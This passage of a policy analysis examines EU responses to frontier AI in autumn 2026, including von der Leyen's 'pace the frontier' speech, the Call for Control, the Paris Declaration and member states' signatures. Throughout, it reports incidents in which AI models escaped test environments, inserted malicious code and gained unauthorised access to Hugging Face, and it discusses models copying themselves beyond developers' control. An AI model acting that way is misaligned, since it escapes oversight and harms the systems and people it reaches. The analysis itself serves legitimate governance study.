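Autumn 2026 is the closest there is to a test of whether the competitiveness turn limits EU support for binding rules on frontier AI. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, EU leaders treated the technology as more dangerous but kept their growth agenda. Von der Leyen and the leaders of eight member states called for compulsory testing and suggested a new international institution. If the growth agenda were a strong obstacle, they would have avoided new commitments despite their worries. But neither of the autumn's two main international statements on frontier AI names a capability or system that governments should forbid.

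The test is imperfect because other things changed too. In September, the heads of several AI companies began asking for a slowdown, so a politician could support one without seeming hostile to industry. In November, US voters gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. Either change could have encouraged EU officials even without the summer's incidents.

### The State of the Union speech

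On 16 September von der Leyen warned Parliament that advanced models might enable hacking on a scale nobody had foreseen, and that models able to improve themselves were becoming more dangerous. Soares and Jahangir report that she cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. In 2023 she had instead quoted other people's warning about extinction.

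Von der Leyen's call to "pace the frontier" borrowed a phrase from an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published four days earlier (Stanciuc 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). Amodei urged competing developers to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. He also wanted them to ask Washington for an antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives developers a reason to build safely.

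Von der Leyen reasoned that if the people developing the technology wanted to slow down on "self-recursive" models, which help to build better versions of themselves, politicians should be equally clear. The executives' opinion carries some weight because a slowdown could cost them sales. But it may cost them less than it seems to, because an agreement that everyone will improve more slowly lets the companies in front keep their lead, whereas a ceiling on capability lets others catch up. Her argument also depends on the executives' opinion, so it would be much weaker if they changed their minds.

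Cori Crider, director of the Future of Tech Institute, complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". This is fair about the wording, but von der Leyen added her own plans to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning. She also called the AI Act crucial to putting guardrails in place, after not mentioning it in her 2025 speech.

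### The promised meeting with the labs

Von der Leyen's most concrete promise on frontier AI was to invite the main labs to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace development, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She gave no date and did not name the companies. The European Commission repeated the promise in *State of the Union 2026* (2026), its list of the speech's initiatives. A web search found no report that the meeting had taken place, though the Commission may have held it privately or still be planning it.

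The meeting would not create a binding limit. Von der Leyen offered to support an industry effort, and a company could leave a voluntary agreement as soon as a rival pulled ahead. Still, a company that agreed not to train a certain frontier model as part of pacing would be accepting a kind of prohibition.

The Commission could make it easier for the labs to reach an agreement by assuring them in advance that it would not treat a genuine safety slowdown as a cartel. EU competition law forbids companies from agreeing to limit technical development unless the agreement qualifies for an exception. A US antitrust exemption would not protect OpenAI or Anthropic from the Commission, which enforces that law. The assurance would not make an agreement compulsory, and the Commission's list of initiatives does not include such an assurance.

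Stanciuc points out that the Commission already had enforcement powers over the same models, and the AI Office had begun to use those powers in August. The invitation therefore supplemented enforcement.

### Gaining from AI without building the frontier

Von der Leyen also told Parliament that Europe could draw the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it itself. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025, when she had described a European AI as essential for independence. The change brought her closer to Draghi, who had hoped mainly that European industries would adopt AI.

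The competitiveness agenda therefore stayed in place, with more emphasis on using AI. The Commission promised initiatives on industrial AI for health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. Von der Leyen also asked national governments for a pact against gold-plating, the practice of adding national requirements to EU rules. According to Uuk, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, told the AI Board on 18 November how he wanted to speed up adoption.

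Officials were following frontier risk in the same weeks. Two days before Snabe spoke, the AI Office briefed the AI Act's advisory forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, the development von der Leyen wanted to slow.

Europe probably can't regulate frontier AI well while ignoring the frontier. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that expertise at the frontier, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, builds on itself. She thinks Europe doesn't need to win the race to build the largest models but does need technical depth in models and hardware. If she is right, some spending that looks like an attempt to catch up also supports oversight. The AI Office would struggle to check what OpenAI told it if it could not recruit people with experience of very large models.

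Von der Leyen had not given up on European models either. In the same speech she listed gigafactories among the areas where the Commission had already done a lot, and the Commission still intended them to help develop advanced models. Her remark about not needing to develop the frontier may therefore mean that Europe can manage without doing so, more than that it no longer wants to.

### A ban for children, a discussion for frontier AI

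In the same speech, von der Leyen showed much more appetite for binding limits on social media. She announced the EU Kids Act, which the Commission proposed the next day. It would bar children under 13 from social media and allow 13- and 14-year-olds to use only accounts that their parents set up and supervise. Platforms would have to prove that they are safe for children, instead of regulators having to prove that they are harmful. Soares and Jahangir expected the proposal to also cover AI chatbots.

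A similar rule for frontier AI would bar developers from releasing a model, or perhaps from continuing to train it, until they had shown that people could control it. This would address much of Risto Uuk's complaint about missing red lines. Uuk praised von der Leyen for being "unusually direct" about advanced models, but he also wanted independent evaluation of the most powerful ones.

A better explanation for this difference than competitiveness worries is that the EU can enforce an age limit on any platform that serves European children, whatever other countries do, but cannot stop a company from training a model in Texas. A platform's effects on children are also easier to study than the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. Competitiveness worries are a poor explanation because the Kids Act would burden companies too, and Washington might well object to it, since the largest platforms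 are American.

Members of Parliament had mixed reactions to the pacing call. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed out that few of the leading developers are European. This is an objection to limits the EU would set alone, and also a reason to seek an international agreement.

Bram Vranken's charge of irony is only partly right, because the Omnibus loosened some rules but did not change those relevant to the dangers von der Leyen described.

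### The Call for Control

Five days after the speech, von der Leyen signed a joint statement with leaders or ministers from 20 countries, eight of them in the EU (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The statement stayed open for further signatures, and Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the number of countries at 21 by the next day. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

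The signatories refer to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They state a principle and make three demands. The statement concerns frontier models and has no legal force. The table shows how close each part comes to a binding limit and what it would need to become one.

| Part of the Call | Nearest thing to a limit | What is missing |
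| --- | --- | --- |
| Principle: AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control | A system outside human control would break the principle | A definition of control, and a consequence for the developer |
| Companies: mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluation | A company could not release an untested model | A law that requires the test, and a result that blocks release |
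| Governments and regional organisations: common standards and shared incident reports | None | A forbidden act |
| UN members: explore an institution that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states at capability thresholds | Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting | Agreed thresholds, and a power to stop development |

The signatories address their demand for mandatory testing to companies, which can commit themselves to testing, but only a government can make it mandatory for their competitors. The EU has already done much of this through the AI Act, so the signatories are in effect asking other countries to catch up. That would also remove any disadvantage Mistral suffers from having to test its models while a foreign rival does not.

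Testing before deployment would not have prevented the incident at Hugging Face either. OpenAI was already testing its models when they escaped, and the test environment failed. A requirement to test more models would also have to require containing them during the tests, which the signatories do not ask for.

The proposed institution is the most ambitious part. Governments might agree, for example, that a model able to copy itself onto other computers crosses a threshold. If a developer reported such a model or inspectors found one, the institution would check the finding and call the member states together to decide what to do. Under a red line, the states would already have agreed that nobody may build such a model, and would meet to deal with a violation. Under the Call, they would start negotiating only once the model existed, when its developer and home government had the most to lose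 from stopping.

Still, governments could not enforce a ban without much of the same machinery, including standards for measuring capabilities and a way to verify what other countries' developers were doing. The EU had asked for shared audit methods at the UN in May, and here the Commission President supported a possible institution to use them. That goes further than the scientific panel she proposed in 2023, which would only have assessed evidence. But the signatories asked UN members only to "explore" creating the institution, which governments could do for years without agreeing to anything.

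Von der Leyen's signature did not commit the EU. The leaders of 19 member states were not on the September list, and the governments in the Council would have to authorise negotiations on a treaty.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November another group of governments signed a declaration in Paris, this time with AI companies. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* gives six countries and ten companies as signatories, while a list of 10 November in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine of each. The countries include Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and three EU members (Finland, France and the Netherlands), but not the United States or China. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta.

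Germany, which had signed the Call, is not on the list, and neither is the Commission. The Commission's absence may not mean it declined to sign, because the list has headings only for heads of state and government and for companies, and von der Leyen fits under neither. Only three of the EU's 27 governments signed the declaration, so it is weak evidence of the EU's position.

The declaration has three main commitments, and all of them fail the test of legal force:

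- **Evaluation.** The signatories will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It will cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, which would let a country without its own experts compare models.
- **Responsibility.** The signatories promise strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, throughout a model's life. Governments accept that their laws should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
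- **Warning.** The signatories will share information about serious incidents and early signs of danger. Governments will offer confidential channels for employees who report systemic risks.

None of these commitments forbids developing or releasing any model. The promise of strict compliance comes closest, because it would commit signatories to obeying a standard that forbids a dangerous capability if a national authority adopted one, but it requires nothing where an authority has set no standard.

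The declaration is weaker than the Call on testing. The leaders who signed the Call wanted mandatory testing before deployment. In Paris, the developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company could read this as permission to continue as before. The weaker wording may have been needed to get companies to sign the declaration, whereas the Call only made demands of them.

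The declaration is stronger on the period before release, which the AI Act may not cover and during which OpenAI's models escaped. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down a model "during training and internal use", but only for operations within their control. If a model copied itself to somebody else's servers, the developer could keep this commitment and still be unable to stop the copy.

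The signatories also acknowledge the danger of abliteration, which alters a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Anyone who can download a model can try it. But the signatories want to preserve the benefits of open models, which matter to Mistral and Hugging Face, so they did not agree to limit what developers may release for download. A red line on openly releasing dangerous models would probably have divided them.

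They also say they want to lay the foundations for safe adoption of AI, and they present predictable rules as something companies need. The Commission's action plan of April 2025 similarly credited the AI Act with giving investors legal certainty. A growth-minded government can easily sign a safety text like this declaration, because it treats oversight as a way to sell more AI and imposes no burden that would slow that government's companies down.

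### The Dublin meeting

On 13 November, the EU's national leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI. António Costa had announced that they would focus on strengthening the EU's "competitiveness and AI sovereignty" and contributing to international cooperation on governance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026).

The two guest speakers were Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, who spoke about Europe's place in the AI industry, and Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke about safety, jobs and the wider effects on society, according to the programme in Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). In 2025 they had been on opposite sides over the rules for general-purpose models. Mistral supported pausing the rules, while Hinton signed a letter about developers cutting back their safety testing.

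The results leaned towards industry. Costa concluded that Europe had to speed up adoption, reduce its critical dependencies and attract more investment, and said the EU's next long-term budget would be decisive. Von der Leyen estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider ambitions in technological sovereignty, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. The €30 billion she expected for the seven gigafactories is about 6 per cent of that. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that the gigafactory plan was stalling.

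French President Emmanuel Macron announced that he and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten would host European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December to strengthen the continent's independence. Both countries had just signed the Paris Declaration, which endorsed controls on frontier models. Neither leader seems to have seen a conflict between endorsing these controls and promoting European companies. There was little conflict, because the declaration set no limit that would hold those companies back.

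The leaders left Dublin with an investment agenda. Costa stressed the importance of supervision and international cooperation, but said the EU would return to AI governance in February 2027. He also wanted to make AI's effect on society a central theme of a social summit that year.

The postponement suggests that EU leaders considered guardrails less urgent than investment, even after the summer's incidents. But they may also have taken up investment first because of how the EU works. The leaders control its long-term budget and were already negotiating it, but they cannot pass laws, and the Commission enforces the AI Act without them. Informal meetings also do not normally adopt binding decisions. It would be stronger evidence of reluctance if the leaders met in February with a concrete proposal before them and put off guardrails again.

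For the same reason, the European Council planned for 26 and 27 November was unlikely to decide on limits for frontier AI. Costa wanted the leaders to discuss Ukraine's financing there, and von der Leyen had promised a proposal on paying for technological sovereignty at the next meeting.

### Looking for partners

The EU's main difficulty in seeking an international agreement on AI is the US government. Henna Virkkunen has nevertheless pledged to pursue one. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report by Barbara Moens and Henry Foy, the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact after the US midterm elections. Commission officials hoped that a weakened Donald Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make agreement more likely. Voter surveys suggested that worries about AI and data centres had contributed to the Democrats' victory.

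Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. The Democrats in Congress cannot produce a treaty on their own, however, because the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the senators present must approve them. They could pass testing requirements for American developers, which would remove much of the EU's fear of acting alone, but Trump could veto them.

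Virkkunen said the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents like the one at Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again. The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the groups behind the Call and the Paris Declaration. According to Stanciuc, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants to broker a global AI agreement during the United Kingdom's upcoming G20 presidency.

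Reports of the renewed push do not make clear what the pact would contain. The Commission complains that competition leads developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing. An agreement that addressed this would require tests before release. It would be binding if governments wrote it as a treaty, but it need not include a red line.

Canada has become the EU's closest partner on the subject. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, attended the State of the Union speech, in which von der Leyen offered to make Canada the EU's first associate member and build a technology alliance with it. Carney signed the Call, and Canada signed the Paris Declaration. According to Carolan's *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (2026), Carney was also a guest in Dublin the day before the AI meeting, when European leaders discussed security.

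Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney used to chair. That body monitors the world's financial system for risks and recommends rules, but its members are not legally required to adopt them. If the new board worked the same way, it could warn governments about dangerous models and press them to act, but it couldn't forbid anything. That might suit the EU, since joining would not require agreement on a ban and members could start work without waiting for every major power.

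In an open letter in November, The Future Society and other safety groups asked the EU's leaders to back the board and called for fuller enforcement of the AI Act. They probably would not have asked for that backing if the EU had already committed to it.

The Commission has also not decided whether to pursue tighter rules, because other governments may not follow, according to The New York Times, which drew on more than 20 interviews. This is the clearest evidence that the fear of falling behind still restrains the Commission. That fear also gives it a reason to want a rule shared with other governments, and the fear would weaken if the United States accepted one.

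### How the record compares with the predictions

If the EU accepts that others will build frontier AI, it gives up less by supporting a worldwide limit. Stronger support for such limits should therefore have followed von der Leyen's remark in September, and to some extent it did. She signed the Call within five days, and by late November the Commission was renewing its push for a global agreement.

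But the perceived danger was also rising when the remark was made, and its effect is hard to separate from that of lower ambitions. The illustrative calculation of what a limit is worth to the EU subtracts 5 for retaliation and slower access to models. A worldwide limit was then worth −1 to an EU hoping for 30 per cent of frontier development and 4 to one expecting 5 per cent. But an EU still hoping for 30 per cent would gain 9 if it came to believe that the limit would prevent twice as much harm. A greater fear of AI could therefore explain the change in tone even if European ambitions had not changed.

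The same invented numbers help explain why the Commission can be more frightened and still undecided about acting alone. With a 5 per cent share, the EU would originally have been 0.5 worse off if it alone had applied a limit. If the harm doubles, it would only break even, before counting any American retaliation. The incidents make a worldwide limit look much better, but they barely improve the case for one that only the EU applies.

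This explanation fits the record better than a simple fear of AI limits, which would lead the EU to avoid or oppose global rules. Von der Leyen instead endorsed compulsory testing and a possible institution to verify compliance. The record fits equally well with the idea that a common rule removes the disadvantage of acting alone, since the Commission hesitates over rules that others may not follow but seeks an agreement that would include the United States. Its interest in China's participation is less clear. Virkkunen mentioned the G20 and the UN, where China has a seat, but the reported hopes are about Congress.

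The EU's hope for European frontier developers also still explains part of its position. If that hope matters, the EU should accept shared testing but resist caps on training, and the EU did accept the testing. No government in the Call or the Paris Declaration proposed a cap, so events that autumn did not show whether the EU would resist one. The EU did not propose one either, although von der Leyen had told Parliament that it was time to slow down self-improving models. A worldwide cap would be one way to do that, and an EU with little to lose would have had a reason to ask for it.

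## Differences between member states and between publics

EU governments faced the same incidents and economic pressures in 2026, but they did not all sign the same statements about frontier AI. The pattern of signatures does not support the idea that competitiveness worries lower the appetite for global limits. If they did, the governments least willing to sign should have been those with their own AI developers and those that pressed hardest to loosen or delay the AI Act. But two of the three governments that resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023 signed one of the two statements issued in autumn 2026, while most other EU governments signed neither.

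### The resistance of 2023

In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models. Reuters reported that the three governments wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself.

France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, and he campaigned against strict rules for AI models. France, Germany and Italy wanted lighter rules, but the AI Act kept binding duties for these models, and the ambassadors of all 27 governments approved it in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested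 €15 million. This weakened the argument that lighter rules would protect a purely European alternative to the American companies.

The joint paper appeared ten months before the Draghi report, so the competitiveness turn cannot have caused this resistance, though earlier worries about competitiveness may have.

France also had doubts about the danger. Its AI commission called existential risk from powerful models hypothetical, according to a 2024 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign policy think tank. The analysis warned that countries might accept security-focused rules in exchange for access to AI, even if those rules concentrated development in a few countries. A government with this worry would see a global limit as a way for the leading countries to stay ahead rather than as a restraint on them.

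The three governments resisted EU rules, but in May 2024 they all signed the Seoul statement, an international text in which ministers agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks, for example by helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. The UK government listed only two other EU members among the signatories, the Netherlands and Spain.

### Who signed

The table compares eight member states. The Call for Control is the September 2026 appeal for mandatory testing and a possible international institution. The Paris Declaration is the weaker text that governments and AI companies signed in November.

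| State | Co-wrote the 2023 paper | Signed the Seoul statement, May 2024 | On the Call's first list, 21 September 2026 | On the Paris list, 10 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Netherlands | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finland | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sweden | No | No | No | No |
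| Poland | No | No | No | No |

Both autumn texts stayed open to new signatures, so some of these entries may change. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were the only states added to the Paris Declaration between the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the next day's list from the Government of the Netherlands.

Nine of the 27 member states signed at least one of the two texts: France and the eight on the President of Finland's first list for the Call. Two of the three states that wrote the 2023 paper signed at least one, compared with seven of the other 24. The share was higher among the three, which is the opposite of the prediction, but three cases are too few to support a pattern. Three member states picked at random would include two or more signatories about a quarter of the time.

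Support for delaying the AI Act does little to distinguish governments from one another. No government voted against the AI Omnibus or abstained in June 2026, so by then all eight states in the table had accepted a delay to the high-risk rules. The governments that wanted the delay earliest might be the most worried about competitiveness. Poland raised the idea in June 2025 and, as the prediction implies, signed neither of the autumn's texts. But 17 other member states also signed neither, and the delay that became law did not change the rules for frontier models.

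### France

France is the hardest member state to explain by competitiveness alone. It has the EU's best-known model developer and a history of opposing strict rules for models, and it was missing from the Call, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out in its headline. But seven weeks later Macron hosted the Paris Declaration.

France was interested in AI regulation in September. According to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), Macron was discussing it with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, at about the time the Call was taking shape. The French government was also pressing the UN Security Council to focus on AI and security. France does not seem to have rejected the Call's aims, because the declaration it later hosted names the Call as part of the groundwork for cooperation.

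France may have preferred the Paris Declaration's weaker wording on testing because it sets lower expectations for Mistral. If so, competitiveness worries had only a small effect, since the AI Act already requires Mistral to test any model with systemic risk.

Macron may also have wanted a text that American companies would sign. Newsday reported that at the G7 summit in June he called the US order that cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models "strictly nationalist", but thought it good that US officials saw the danger. The National (2026) described the G7's offer of a "trusted partnership" to AI executives as a bid to get frontier models shared. A country that depends on foreign models has an economic reason to stay on good terms with their makers, which favours signing safety texts with them, but not texts that would restrict them much.

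Macron may instead have preferred to lead his own initiative, in which case France's absence from the Call would not show how willing it is to accept limits on AI.

### Finland and its neighbours

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, also signed, making Finland the only country with two names on the first list. Finland later signed the Paris Declaration. It has no AI developer near the frontier, which fits the idea that countries with little to lose will support worldwide limits.

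Stubb said countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). In the same release, Norwegian Prime Minister Støre praised AI's potential to make companies more competitive, but said the most advanced models had to develop at a pace that kept them under control. Norway is not in the EU, but his reasoning is close to von der Leyen's in her State of the Union speech five days earlier. Both wanted companies to use AI quickly and frontier developers to slow down.

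Sweden and Poland also have no frontier developer, but neither signed. How close a country is to the two leaders who wrote the Call better predicts whether it signed. The first list included four of the six EU members in the Nordic and Baltic region (Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Latvia) and four of the other 21 (Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain).

Personal ties may explain some of this. Zeff and colleagues report that Støre texted Carney about the plan and Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Carney had already been working on the subject, so his quick reply doesn't mean he signed without thinking. But it suggests that some leaders joined because someone they knew and trusted asked them to, without their ministries first estimating the cost to industry.

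Leaders could also be sure that signing would not slow any domestic company soon. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) questioned the prospects for global rules because the United States and China were absent. Since signing had little immediate effect, not signing is weak evidence that a government opposes limits.

### Sweden

Of the eight states, Sweden comes closest to what the competitiveness explanation predicts. It was the first government to fully back the Commission's plan on using sensitive data to detect bias, and it signed neither of the autumn's texts on frontier AI. On 2 December, heads of government and technology companies signed a declaration on strengthening Europe as a leading power in technology and innovation, which Regeringskansliet's *Deklaration om att stärka Europas ställning som en ledande kraft inom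 teknik* (2026) lists among Sweden's international agreements. Sweden therefore seems to have been willing to sign a text about Europe's technological strength, but not one about controlling frontier AI.

Sweden may be absent from the Call simply because its politicians were preoccupied by the general election on 13 September, eight days before the Call appeared. But the election does not explain why Sweden was still missing from the Paris list in November.

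A government could sign a text about strength and also sign texts about control. Macron and Jetten, who convened the December meeting, had both signed the Paris Declaration. Between the two events, Macron called in Dublin for faster decisions and greater investment, according to *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges* (Zhao, Zhang and Gao, 2026).

### Developers as an interest

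In November, some European developers went further than their governments. Mistral, Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators, and Domyn, an Italian company that builds models for banks and other regulated industries, all signed the Paris Declaration. The German and Italian governments did not sign.

The companies' signatures are only mild evidence that they want limits. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration has no shared risk limits. Mistral had also joined the chief executives' July 2025 call to pause the AI Act. The company seems to accept voluntary commitments shared with its competitors but oppose binding duties that start soon. Signing the declaration put Mistral at no disadvantage against OpenAI and Anthropic, which also signed.

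Whether Mistral would resist a binding global limit probably depends on the type of limit. A cap on computing power set above what the leading American companies use would not affect it for years. A ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models (the numbers needed to run them) would be more likely to affect its business, because Mistral lets people download many of its models. So if Mistral's interests shape French policy, France would probably object less to a cap on the largest training runs than to a ban on open release. This is untested, because none of the texts France has signed includes either proposal.

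The Netherlands has a different kind of interest because its chip-machine maker, ASML, gains when developers build more data centres. A worldwide cap on computing power could reduce ASML's sales, so the Dutch government has more to lose than most. Yet it is the only one of the eight governments that signed all three of the Seoul statement, the Call and the Paris Declaration. This is the best counterexample to the idea that a commercial stake in AI makes governments avoid the subject. It does not show that the Netherlands would accept a cap, since none of the three texts contains one.

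Germany, which has its own AI developers, helped write a 2023 paper opposing binding rules for AI models. But three years later, Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a call for mandatory testing. He took office in May 2025, so the change may reflect a new government as well as new risks.

### What the public wants

Leaders also answer to voters, and the public can be more cautious than the government. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment noted that public and expert opinion in France favoured caution, while the French AI commission played down existential risk.

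In February 2025, two days after the Paris AI summit ended, the Commission published a Eurobarometer survey of more than 26,000 people across the EU on AI and work. About 84 per cent agreed that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. More than 60 per cent viewed robots and AI at work positively, and over 70 per cent thought these technologies raised productivity. Most Europeans apparently saw no contradiction between using AI at work and controlling it.

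Despite its later publication date, the survey describes opinion before the competitiveness turn, because the interviews took place in April and May 2024, before the Draghi report. The questions also concerned the workplace, and someone who wants an employer to be open about its hiring software may have no view on whether a company should be allowed to train a self-improving model.

The Pew Research Center, an American pollster, surveyed people in 25 countries, nine of them in the EU, in the first half of 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that in the median country 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. Most of the rest were equally concerned and excited. Pew also asked whether people trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was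 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

The trust figures are relevant to the argument that the EU lost its credibility because of the competitiveness turn. A few months after the Draghi report, more people trusted the EU to regulate AI than trusted either of the countries that lead AI development. But the interviews took place before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, and the answers could reflect the EU's general reputation more than knowledge of its AI law. Sixteen of the 25 countries surveyed are outside the EU, so the medians don't measure European opinion.

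These two surveys cannot show whether public demand for limits fell as the Commission's speeches moved from extinction risk to investment. The first measured opinion before the turn and the second soon after it began, but they used different questions and sampled different populations. Neither covered whether governments should pause or ban the development of dangerous AI, or how much growth people would give up for safety. Testing for a fall would require asking comparable samples the same question before September 2024, after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and after the incidents of summer 2026. The last comparison matters most, because a rise in concern after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face could hide an earlier fall.

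The answers would also depend on the wording. Most people have little reason to oppose a ban on dangerous AI when the question mentions the danger but not the cost. Some of the same people would probably answer differently if asked whether Europe should accept slower growth to keep a ban that China might ignore, which is the question officials face.
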